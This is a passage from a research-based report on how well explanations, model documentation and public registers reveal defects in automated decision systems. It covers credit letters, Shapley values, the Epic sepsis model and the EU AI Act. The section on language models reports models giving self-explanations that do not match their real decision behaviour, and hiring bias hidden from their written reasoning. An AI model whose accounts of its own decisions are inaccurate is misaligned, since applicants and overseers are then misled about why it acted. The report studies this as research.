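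Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the choice of comparison group changes the main reason given for declining a credit applicant. They simulated credit files, trained a model on them and set a cutoff that declined the riskiest 20%. They then compared each declined applicant with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, and with the people in that range whose files most resembled the applicant's. The main reason changed for 32% of the declined applicants. One of them had a recent, seriously late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. Late payments were the main reason when she was compared with the broad sample, but her use of credit was the main reason when she was compared with people who had also paid late. The researchers chose this case because the shift was unusually large.

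They had written the simulation, so they also knew every applicant's true risk. When they replaced the model with the true risk formula and kept the broad sample, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. The model's errors therefore changed the reasons much less than the choice of comparison group did. This model was accurate, and a badly broken one might change the reasons more. But a reader who sees an unexpected reason can't tell whether it came from the model's errors or from the comparison group.

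### Dividing a score with Shapley values

In newer credit models the effect of one factor can depend on another, so there is no table of points to read. Lenders can instead use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. The Shapley value, a widely used version, starts from a reference applicant, for example someone the lender approved. It switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values and records how much the score changes at each step. Since the change can depend on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. With n factors, the share of factor j is:

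φ(j) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group of factors S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. The score v(S) is the one the model gives when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before j. With two factors the formula becomes:

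φ(1) = ½ × [ v(1) − v(none) ] + ½ × [ v(1 and 2) − v(2) ]

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Averaging the effect of the short credit history without and with heavy use of credit gives it a share of ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 0) = 2, and heavy use of credit also gets 2. The applicant also has late payments, which add 3, and many recent credit inquiries, which add 2.5. If the letter has room for two reasons, it will list late payments and inquiries.

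Yet correcting only the credit use figure would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If a bank misreported that figure, the letter gives her no reason to check it. This is a serious weakness because refusal letters are most useful for helping people find errors in their data, and this letter fails to do that even though the calculation is correct.

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposes using Shapley values for refusal letters. The method allows several reference applicants, but the paper's example uses a strong one, at the 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the pass mark suits the letters' purpose better, because it shows the applicant where she fell short of qualifying.

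A Shapley value can show that a model relies heavily on an input, but the reader has to recognise that the model should ignore that input. Shapley values can't show that the model predicts the wrong target.

### "You would have been accepted if"

Anyone with access to the model can test a counterfactual explanation, the kind the CJEU suggested in CK's case, by entering the changed data and checking whether the decision flips. The change should also be small, because an applicant who is told, correctly, that she would have been accepted with ten times her income learns almost nothing about where the model's cutoff lies.

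A true counterfactual that involves only a small change can expose an absurd cutoff, for instance if the applicant would have been approved had she lived across the street. It doesn't show where the cutoff should be. A decision also usually has several true counterfactuals, such as a higher income or a smaller loan, and the firm chooses which to send.

### Tests and methods that disagree

Researchers have several tests of faithfulness, which can give conflicting results. One test, sufficiency, keeps only the factors the explanation names and checks whether the model reaches the same result. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or an unpaid loan, and an applicant has both. A letter that names only the bankruptcy passes the sufficiency test, because the bankruptcy is enough for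 a refusal, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model would still refuse her for the unpaid loan.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that these two tests and a third can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that whoever picks a test must justify it by the purpose of the explanation, not that the tests are useless. A regulator therefore learns little from a firm's statement that its explanations are "faithful" unless the firm names the test.

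Attribution methods also give differing accounts of what a model relied on. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

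The researchers then ran six methods on several models, using data that included 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants. On a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in partly reversed order for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, perhaps because they contain 20 factors instead of seven. When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, 86% of the answers either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or amounted to not knowing.

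Explanation methods conflict partly because they measure slightly different things. Agreement between them would not prove an explanation right either, since *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of agreement as something developers can adjust when they train a model.

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre, worked with Stanford researchers to test commercial tools made for lenders. It says they applied tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, to a range of credit models. The resulting white paper, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (FinRegLab, 2023), assessed the tools' fidelity, or faithfulness, and their consistency with one another. In a shorter paper of the same name, Blattner, Stark and colleagues asked whether such tools help lenders find less discriminatory models. The team built the credit models for the study, so the tests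 assessed the tools and could not reveal a defect in any lender's deployed model.

A firm can also deliberately produce explanations that hide what its model relies on, so a plausible explanation from an interested party is weak evidence that the model is sound.

### Experiments with planted faults

The most direct way to test whether explanations reveal defects is to build a model with a known fault and see whether people notice it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model to tell birds from dogs using photos in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model relied on the scenery, and when shown backgrounds without animals, it still chose the matching label 97% of the time. Attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that mattered to the model's prediction, correctly highlighted the background.

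The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. For models that relied on the background, most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected. They still did not firmly reject these models, and some recommended selling them. They rejected a model trained on wrongly labelled photos, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

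A larger experiment tested whether explanations reveal a fault when nobody has warned the reader about it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults in models that read hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's tag to every image of a child before puberty, so the model could identify that category from the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm each fault, the researchers added the planted signal to other images and counted the model as faulty if its answer switched to the associated category more than 85% of the time.

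In the user study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a model before. The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible false signals. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
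|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among people who had not been warned, attribution maps and concept tests lowered the typical rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. The only group that clearly rejected the model had been warned and used the concept test, which requires the user to name a suspected signal before the software can check for it.

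Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms. The attribution maps highlighted the hospital tag even when the model ignored it, so an engineer could not conclude from a highlighted tag that the model was using it. If she looked only at X-rays without tags, the maps showed little sign of a problem. The methods were poor at revealing a model's reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

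These were image models, and the results may not carry over fully to credit or hiring. A list of factors is easier to read than a map of pixels, and a loan officer who sees "postcode" at the top needs no training to become suspicious. But an applicant sees only her own case, whereas the participants could compare several images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanation methods may reveal unknown faults. Like the study it builds on, it compares explanations from a faulty model with those from a sound one. Someone examining a deployed system usually has no sound version to compare it with.

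### Language models that explain their own decisions

A firm that uses a language model to screen applicants can ask the model for its reasons. The answer will be fluent but may not match what the model did. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on tasks such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers first asked for a prediction on every possible combination of inputs, so they knew exactly where each model's predictions changed. Then they asked the models what would have changed their predictions.

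The changes the models suggested reversed the income prediction 97% of the time, but were often far larger than necessary. In the house price task, OpenAI's o3 often raised every feature to its maximum. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, only 36% of the answers on income reversed the prediction, so an applicant who followed such advice would probably be refused again.

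*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with ten open models on film reviews and short logic tasks. Larger models did better, with the share of edits that changed the model's own answer rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When the researchers told the models to identify their key evidence first, the edits matched human reasoning more closely but changed the answer less often, which made the explanations less faithful to the model.

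*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers more favourable evidence. It tested whether seeing a model's explanation of one answer helped other AI models predict that model's answer to a similar question. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations closed 11% to 37% of the gap between the predictors' original accuracy and perfect accuracy. For example, a rise from 70% to 80% would close a third of the gap. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

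An explanation can help predict a model's individual answers and still fail to reveal a bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested language models on hiring. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender. The models could infer these traits from clues such as a candidate's college. Their written reasoning did not show the bias, which the researchers found by comparing interview rates across many candidates.

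Some stated reasons are easier to check. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, studied small open models that had to choose among several answers, each with a short profile, and say what was missing from a rejected one. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact. If an employer's model made this mistake and the employer passed on the reason, the job applicant could catch it at once.

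When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again. In one of three sets of tests, but not the other two, this changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile. The clearest result was that even the irrelevant sentence had more effect on the rival the model had named than on an option it had not mentioned. So a changed decision does not by itself show that the stated reason was the real one.

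People are also poor judges of these explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study in which the more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they became at spotting wrong answers. Participants rated explanations written independently of the model's reasoning most helpful and the model's actual reasoning traces least helpful.

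Developers are trying to improve models' explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for naming the factors that influenced its decision and leaving out those that didn't. Before giving the reward, the researchers must change the inputs and observe whether the decision changes, which is a direct test of the model.

### What engineers can do that applicants cannot

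Explanations have helped people find faults when they could work with the model itself. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in the recordings used to train a model that recognises emotions. The explanations located the coughs with a score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers argue that the explanations would have exposed the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. They may be right, but they already knew to look for coughs. Explanations of a model trained on clean recordings also gave some weight to a cough, so a developer would have needed a further test to tell the two models apart.

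*UNMASK* (2026) describes such a test for models that classify text. The method first identifies possible shortcuts, such as a word that often appears in positive reviews. It then collects negative reviews that contain the word. If the model classifies these as positive more often than negative reviews without the word, it probably relies on the word. The researchers then take only the shortcuts that pass this screening and alter texts to test whether they cause the predictions. The method requires the model and a large set of examples with known answers.

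Access also lets researchers repair models. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students examined models that base their decisions on concepts people can recognise, and marked the concepts that should not matter so that the researchers could remove them and retrain the model. The researchers who studied hiring found the patterns inside their models associated with race and gender and neutralised them, which reduced the bias in every scenario they tested.

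The people in these studies could rerun the model, had the skill to interpret the results, and knew what kind of fault to look for. An applicant with a letter usually has none of these advantages, though applicants sometimes suspect a fault. The researchers found the faults by examining models and data, and they didn't need a legally required explanation. All of these cases come from research models, so they show that engineers can find faults this way but not how often firms do. An applicant's letter could still help if it contains a reason strange enough to make someone with access to the model run the test.

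## Reading model documentation and public registers

Unlike a refusal letter, a technical file covers many decisions, so it could reveal unequal results between groups. But the entries must be specific, and the reader must know which ones to compare.

### How to read an Annex IV file

Seven of the nine headings in Annex IV of the AI Act could help a reader find a defect, if evidence supports the entries under them.

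| Entry in the file | Defect it could expose | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| General description: purpose and version | Performance below the claim | Proof that the version on sale is the version the provider tested |
| Development: design choices and what the system optimises for | Badly chosen target | The exact definition of the outcome, and a reason for accepting any stand-in |
| Development: origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of data | Badly chosen target; unequal results | Dates, places, numbers of people in each group, and how many records the provider discarded |
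| Development: validation and testing | Performance below the claim; some coding errors | Signed and dated reports on data the model had not seen in training, with counts of each type of mistake |
| Functioning: limits, accuracy for specific groups, unintended outcomes | Unequal results; unsafe behaviour | Results and sample sizes for each group, and tests outside normal use |
| Suitability of the performance measures | Performance below the claim | False alarms and missed cases at the cutoff that users will apply |
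| Risk management | Unsafe behaviour | A test and a result for each risk |
| Changes over the system's life | Coding errors | A change log, with a new test after each major change |
| Monitoring after sale | Performance that falls over time | A named measure, and a level at which the provider must act |

The other two headings cover the technical standards the provider applied and its declaration that the system complies with the Act. Neither can expose a defect, because a provider can apply a standard and sign a declaration for a faulty model.

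A reader can find some faults by comparing two entries. If a hospital model's stated purpose is to find the sickest patients but its listed output is the predicted cost of care, the reader can see without any data that the target was badly chosen. If the change log lists a new version in March but the latest test report dates from January, the provider has no evidence that the version on sale works.

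Unequal results are harder to find because averages hide them. Imagine a test on 10,000 people in which the model is right for 95% of a group of 9,000 and for 55% of the other 1,000. The overall accuracy still looks respectable:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91%

Separate results for each group would show the gap, but only if each group is large enough. In a group of 20 people, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by five percentage points, so a difference of that size is weak evidence of a real gap.

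### What vendors and governments leave out

Researchers have already examined documents similar to an Annex IV file. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for companies selling AI to US state and local governments. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, designed the form. No law requires it, but in practice vendors need one to join the coalition or sell to its members.

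Two of the researchers scored 39 completed forms from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of them got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Of the 39, 21 reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number.

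The numbers vendors did report were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer cannot tell what counted as a correct response or how hard the questions were. No vendor reported a test on public data that an outsider could repeat. Another vendor answered the question about performance by saying its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70% to 90%, which does not help a buyer judge whether the reports are correct.

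I would not expect a buyer to find a fault from these forms alone.

A missing result is a reason for suspicion, but when more than half the vendors omit it, readers cannot use the omission to tell bad products from good ones. The coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate.

Model cards, the short documents that developers publish with a model, contain more about performance. They follow a format that Google researchers proposed in 2019. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, compiled 43 requirements from ethics guidelines, documentation frameworks and earlier studies, and checked ten cards against them. They drew five cards at random from those earlier studies had praised, and five from the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

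All ten cards had some information on the quality of the data, the training or the results. Five also provided training or evaluation data, so a skilled reader could download the model and repeat at least some of the tests. But none explained how the developer had checked the model's outputs for bias, and only one reported an audit. Several included a warning about possible bias but didn't specify its size or whom it affected. A warning like that applies to almost any model, so it doesn't help anyone find a particular fault.

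Ten cards are a small sample, and the researchers recorded whether a topic appeared, not whether the information was correct. Some omissions are also unavoidable. For example, the developer of a general-purpose model can't report how it treats women in hiring before an employer has decided how to use it.

Public registers contain the least information about performance. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing 409 systems from 42 government bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all of them. It counted features such as users and suppliers, then coded how the descriptions dealt with data, uncertainty and human judgment. About 24% of the entries did not specify what data the system used. Many mentioned no risks or limits, even for tasks such as classification, where some mistakes are inevitable.

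Fuzzy Search, a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods, uses 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags. A reader could not find out from the register whether the tool regularly confuses people with similar names. The fields that Das and colleagues list don't include error rates. They studied the descriptions and did not test the systems, so their results don't show how many of the 409 systems are faulty.

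A system can also be missing from a register. Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process visa applications, is not listed under that name. Canada separately requires departments to publish impact assessments of automated decision systems, which could give readers more information. But Das and colleagues cite a count of 303 government tools in which only 4% had a publicly available assessment.

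The register is more useful once someone has found a fault elsewhere. Several departments adopted or adapted CANChat, a chatbot from the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator. If one department discovers that its version misquotes regulations, the register can help the others learn that theirs may too.

Annex IV files may turn out better than any of these documents. Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they held back details because competitors could obtain anything they sent to a government. An Annex IV file goes only to authorities and assessment bodies, so providers have one less reason to be vague, but they still want to present their products well.

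### The Epic sepsis model: a claim and its test

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health record software, released a model that warns hospitals which patients may develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported its sepsis model's accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in Michigan. About 7% of the stays involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported.

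In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospitals assign these codes to get paid, and the researchers thought they captured the onset of sepsis too imprecisely to matter to patients. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by flagging cases that doctors already suspect.

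A careful reader could have suspected both problems from a document that gave the definition of sepsis and the list of inputs. Measuring how much they hurt the model's performance took patient records from more than one hospital, because results varied between tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

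Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues then tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). This time the results broadly supported Epic's claim, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site.

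Even an accurate AUC leaves out something that nurses and doctors need to know, which is how many alarms will be false. The Michigan results show why. After exclusions, about 41 of every 1,000 visits involved sepsis. With the cutoff set to catch 60% of these, the model correctly flagged about 25. It also flagged 17% of the 959 visits without sepsis, or about 163. The share of flagged visits that really involved sepsis was therefore:

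25 / (25 + 163) ≈ 13%

At the other three health systems, the share was 20% to 26%. A file that contained only the AUC of 0.82 would be correct, but a hospital could not have told from it that seven in eight flagged patients would not have sepsis. Hospitals also need different cutoffs. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the cutoff at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37.

Documentation of known limits proved more useful. Epic advised hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because it had found them unreliable in its own tests. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and used data from the Michigan hospital to check how many patients it affected. They found that 30% of sepsis cases there met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count, so the model could give no reliable warning for them.

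The researchers who found the first version's defect worked from hospital records and needed no legally mandated disclosure, but they did need Epic's own figure to show that the model performed worse than claimed. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the corrected second version, but more than 100 still used the first.

### The US rule on showing these facts to hospitals

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required makers of certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offers, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer validated it. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. When the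 government adopted the rule in 2023, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give the information to a limited set of identified users, so patients were not the intended readers.

The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, had proposed removing 34 of its 60 criteria and deleting what it called the AI "model card" requirements. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), still deletes the model card requirements but removes fewer criteria. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 and revises seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, also describes a much less sweeping change than the agency had planned.

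ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients and that compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most public commenters opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some replied that the cards' main readers were the staff who buy and oversee software. Many of these algorithms fall outside the FDA's medical device review.

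The commenters' argument about who reads the cards is stronger. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study how a vendor defined sepsis, whereas a purchasing committee can ask about it before the hospital installs the tool. But Nonalgorithmic gives no example of a card that exposed a defect. More than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model seven months after the rule took effect, despite years of published criticism. They may have had practical reasons to wait, such as having to retrain the new version on local data, but the delay suggests that making the facts available was not enough to get a weak model replaced quickly.

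Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. Large hospital systems probably have the staff and bargaining power to do so, but small ones may have neither, and they are also less likely to be able to run their own tests of the model.

### Three gaps in data disclosure laws

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers make three mistakes when they require AI developers to disclose their training data. They ask for information that doesn't serve the stated goal, fail to check it, and assume that disclosure will change what developers do. The paper calls these the specification, enforcement and impact gaps. Its main examples are the AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data.

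The specification gap is the most serious for finding defects. A reader can learn from a description of sources that a developer used websites and books, but an auditor would need a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represent a population. Neither law requires developers to publish these. Even with the whole dataset, the auditor would know little about the model's behaviour. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can correct for unbalanced data during training or introduce a bias despite balanced data.

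The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have this gap too. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, but every defect in the report's list concerns a model's outputs or its data about the person it is judging. The file for the AI Office contains more, including the model's design and training methods. But Annex XI, which lists the file's required contents, requires evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, so an official with the complete file for any other general-purpose model might have no test results to examine.

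Shen and colleagues use food labels to warn that disclosure rules may be poorly enforced. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but officials later stopped checking labels through random samples. AB 2013 could also be poorly enforced, since it names no enforcement agency and violations would probably cost at most $2,500 each under a general consumer law. The AI Act has stronger enforcement provisions, with a standard template for the public summary, a responsible authority, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Checking that a summary is true remains difficult, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a training dataset by querying the finished model.

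The impact gap arises when readers cannot understand a disclosure or have no better product to choose. Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After the United States made sesame labelling compulsory, more foods listed sesame as an ingredient because it was less risky for companies to declare it than to leave it out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

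The AI Act may narrow this gap for businesses. Some vendors in the FactSheet study could not answer questions about training data because they had built their products on another company's model. Article 53 of the Act entitles such vendors to an account of the model's capabilities and limits, which a hiring software firm could use to decide what to test before selling its product to employers.

Researchers launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to score developers on how much they disclose. Ten of its indicators concern data, such as the size and composition of datasets and whether they include personal or copyrighted material. The index makes it easy to see which companies disclose less than their competitors. But Shen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the index, point out that it is unclear what effect better disclosure on each indicator should have. A developer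 could raise its score without fixing its model, so the index cannot measure how many defects disclosure reveals.

### What a written claim makes possible

The best case for documentation is that it commits a company to a claim that others can test. Suppose a vendor's file states that its system answers 90% of residents' questions correctly and defines what counts as correct. A city tries the system on 200 typical questions and gets 160 right answers, or 80%. If the claim held for the city's questions, about 180 answers should have been right, with a standard deviation of:

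√(200 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 4.2

The result is more than four standard deviations below the vendor's claim, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Either the claim was wrong or the system does worse on the city's questions than on the vendor's, and the city has good reason to demand a repair in both cases. If the vendor had claimed only "high accuracy", as one vendor did in a FactSheet, it could have replied that 80% was high.

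A document can also show an inspector where to start. Epic's advice about the first hour led researchers to a group of patients the model could not help, and a tester can use a change log to find the newest code. Bank examiners use model files the same way.

Even a weak answer can prompt useful questions. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so a buyer could ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the system. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using FactSheets to begin a conversation with a vendor, and independent audits, trials and tests to judge the product. A city privacy specialist told them about a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap. A regulator who can fine the company may get less candid answers.

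## What practitioners find when they write the documents

An engineer who is required to document a hiring tool may run a test she would otherwise have skipped and fix the fault it reveals before anyone else reads the file. Faults found and fixed this way do not appear in the public record, so evidence of them has to come from the people who write the files.

Say the team has measured only overall accuracy, and the file asks for accuracy by group. For that question to lead to a repair, five things must happen:

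1. The team reads the question while it can still change the tool.
2. The person who answers knows how the tool works, or asks someone who does.
3. That person runs a new test instead of writing a general sentence.
4. Someone recognises the result as a fault.
5. Someone has the authority to repair the tool or delay its release.

A team that writes its documentation after launch has missed the point when repairs are easiest. Legal staff working alone may not know which test is missing, and a template with ready-made sentences lets the writer skip it. An engineer who can't delay a release may find the fault and still see the tool go on sale. If each of the five steps from question to repair succeeded 70% of the time, independently, only about one question in six would lead to a repair (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

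### Fourteen practitioners in the EU

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) is the closest look at these steps under European law. Between April and December 2025, Wang, Groth and their colleagues interviewed 14 people for about an hour each. Ten worked with data or models in banking, health, retail and other industries, and four were legal and compliance staff at audit firms. The interviewers asked about a real data problem that a compliance risk had brought to light. They also described three invented situations: a deployed model that performs worse for some groups, a useful dataset of unclear origin, and an approaching audit.

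Teams usually wrote their documents after the work was done, and the documents soon went out of date. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language. An engineer said their team drew diagrams of data sources only "when something goes wrong".

The second step also failed. A data analyst recalled that the technical team thought the lawyers were reviewing its procedures, while the lawyers thought the technical team had the procedures under control. A data scientist said the team would want to fix the model that performs worse for some groups, "but the business still wants the model live". A compliance employee said that teams whose first design had passed legal review felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review.

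A few comments hinted that teams sometimes discover problems. One participant said that audits make teams notice slight inconsistencies between their documents, which could reveal, for example, that two teams calculate the same figure differently. Several said they would block the dataset of unclear origin until someone had established how it was collected. Another admitted that the team might experiment with it anyway.

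Wang and Groth asked about a real data problem, but they grouped the answers into themes instead of counting any defects that compliance work had exposed. Their study therefore explains why finding defects is difficult, but not how often it happens.

### Filling in 51 questions

For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues studied 14 employees of a large technology company in the summer of 2020. They gave each employee a 15-page form with 51 questions about a dataset the employee had recently used, then interviewed them about it. The form, which no law required, took its questions from "datasheets for datasets", a format researchers had proposed to make people think about their data.

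Many answers were a single line. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said, and another expected to get by with the minimum. Five people answered some version of "no" when the form asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. A data scientist conceded that the profession falls short in documenting *known* bias. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they wrote down. A team may therefore have known about a fault that its documentation omits.

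The form made some people think. One engineer called it "thought provoking" and began applying the questions to other datasets. But most participants did not see how the questions related to harm to people until the interviewers prompted them. Many also wanted software to fill in the answers, and Heger and colleagues warned that this would defeat the purpose of making people reflect. A firm could then complete the file without anyone considering the questions.

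### Who uses explanation tools inside firms

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Recent studies describe data scientists and engineers whose daily work includes using explanation software such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Some adapt the output to show the factors that matter most to their clients or managers.

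The review also cites a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same kind of overtrust. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that the model was fair.

Technical staff also had trouble explaining such results to managers and compliance staff, who may make the final decision on a release. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where discrimination and privacy laws already applied, firms often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

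More recent studies are more encouraging. Since 2023, more practitioners have described established testing procedures, and some firms now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets. This answers the complaint that paperwork goes unrewarded, although managers can count finished documents more easily than prevented faults. In one study, practitioners said a Google design guide had revealed risks to customers that they had overlooked. The guide was voluntary, but it shows that written questions can help a team notice new risks.

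### Preparing for the AI Act

Firms have only begun to write files for the AI Act. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a 58-question survey of 15 respondents. Only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements, while six were experimenting or adapting their processes. Seven respondents spent less than ten hours a month working out and checking legal obligations, mostly by hand. Ten hours a month is enough to collect existing test results but probably not to design and run many new tests.

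*Enterprise Architecture as a Dynamic Capability for Scalable and Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) reports interviews at large organisations, which varied widely in how prepared they were. One interviewee expected "a lot of documentation" for high-risk uses, while another was not aware of anyone considering the Act. A third said that outside auditors had started asking for a list of every application that uses generative AI or machine learning. A firm needs to know which models it has before it can test them, but such a list does not itself reveal faults.

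Vague rules make the third step easier to skip. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a survey of research on regulatory compliance in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge (38%) named the abstractness of the rules. A team can meet a request for "appropriate" accuracy with a sentence, but it has to do a calculation if asked what share of qualified women the tool rejects at the cutoff in use.

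### The theory of symbolic compliance

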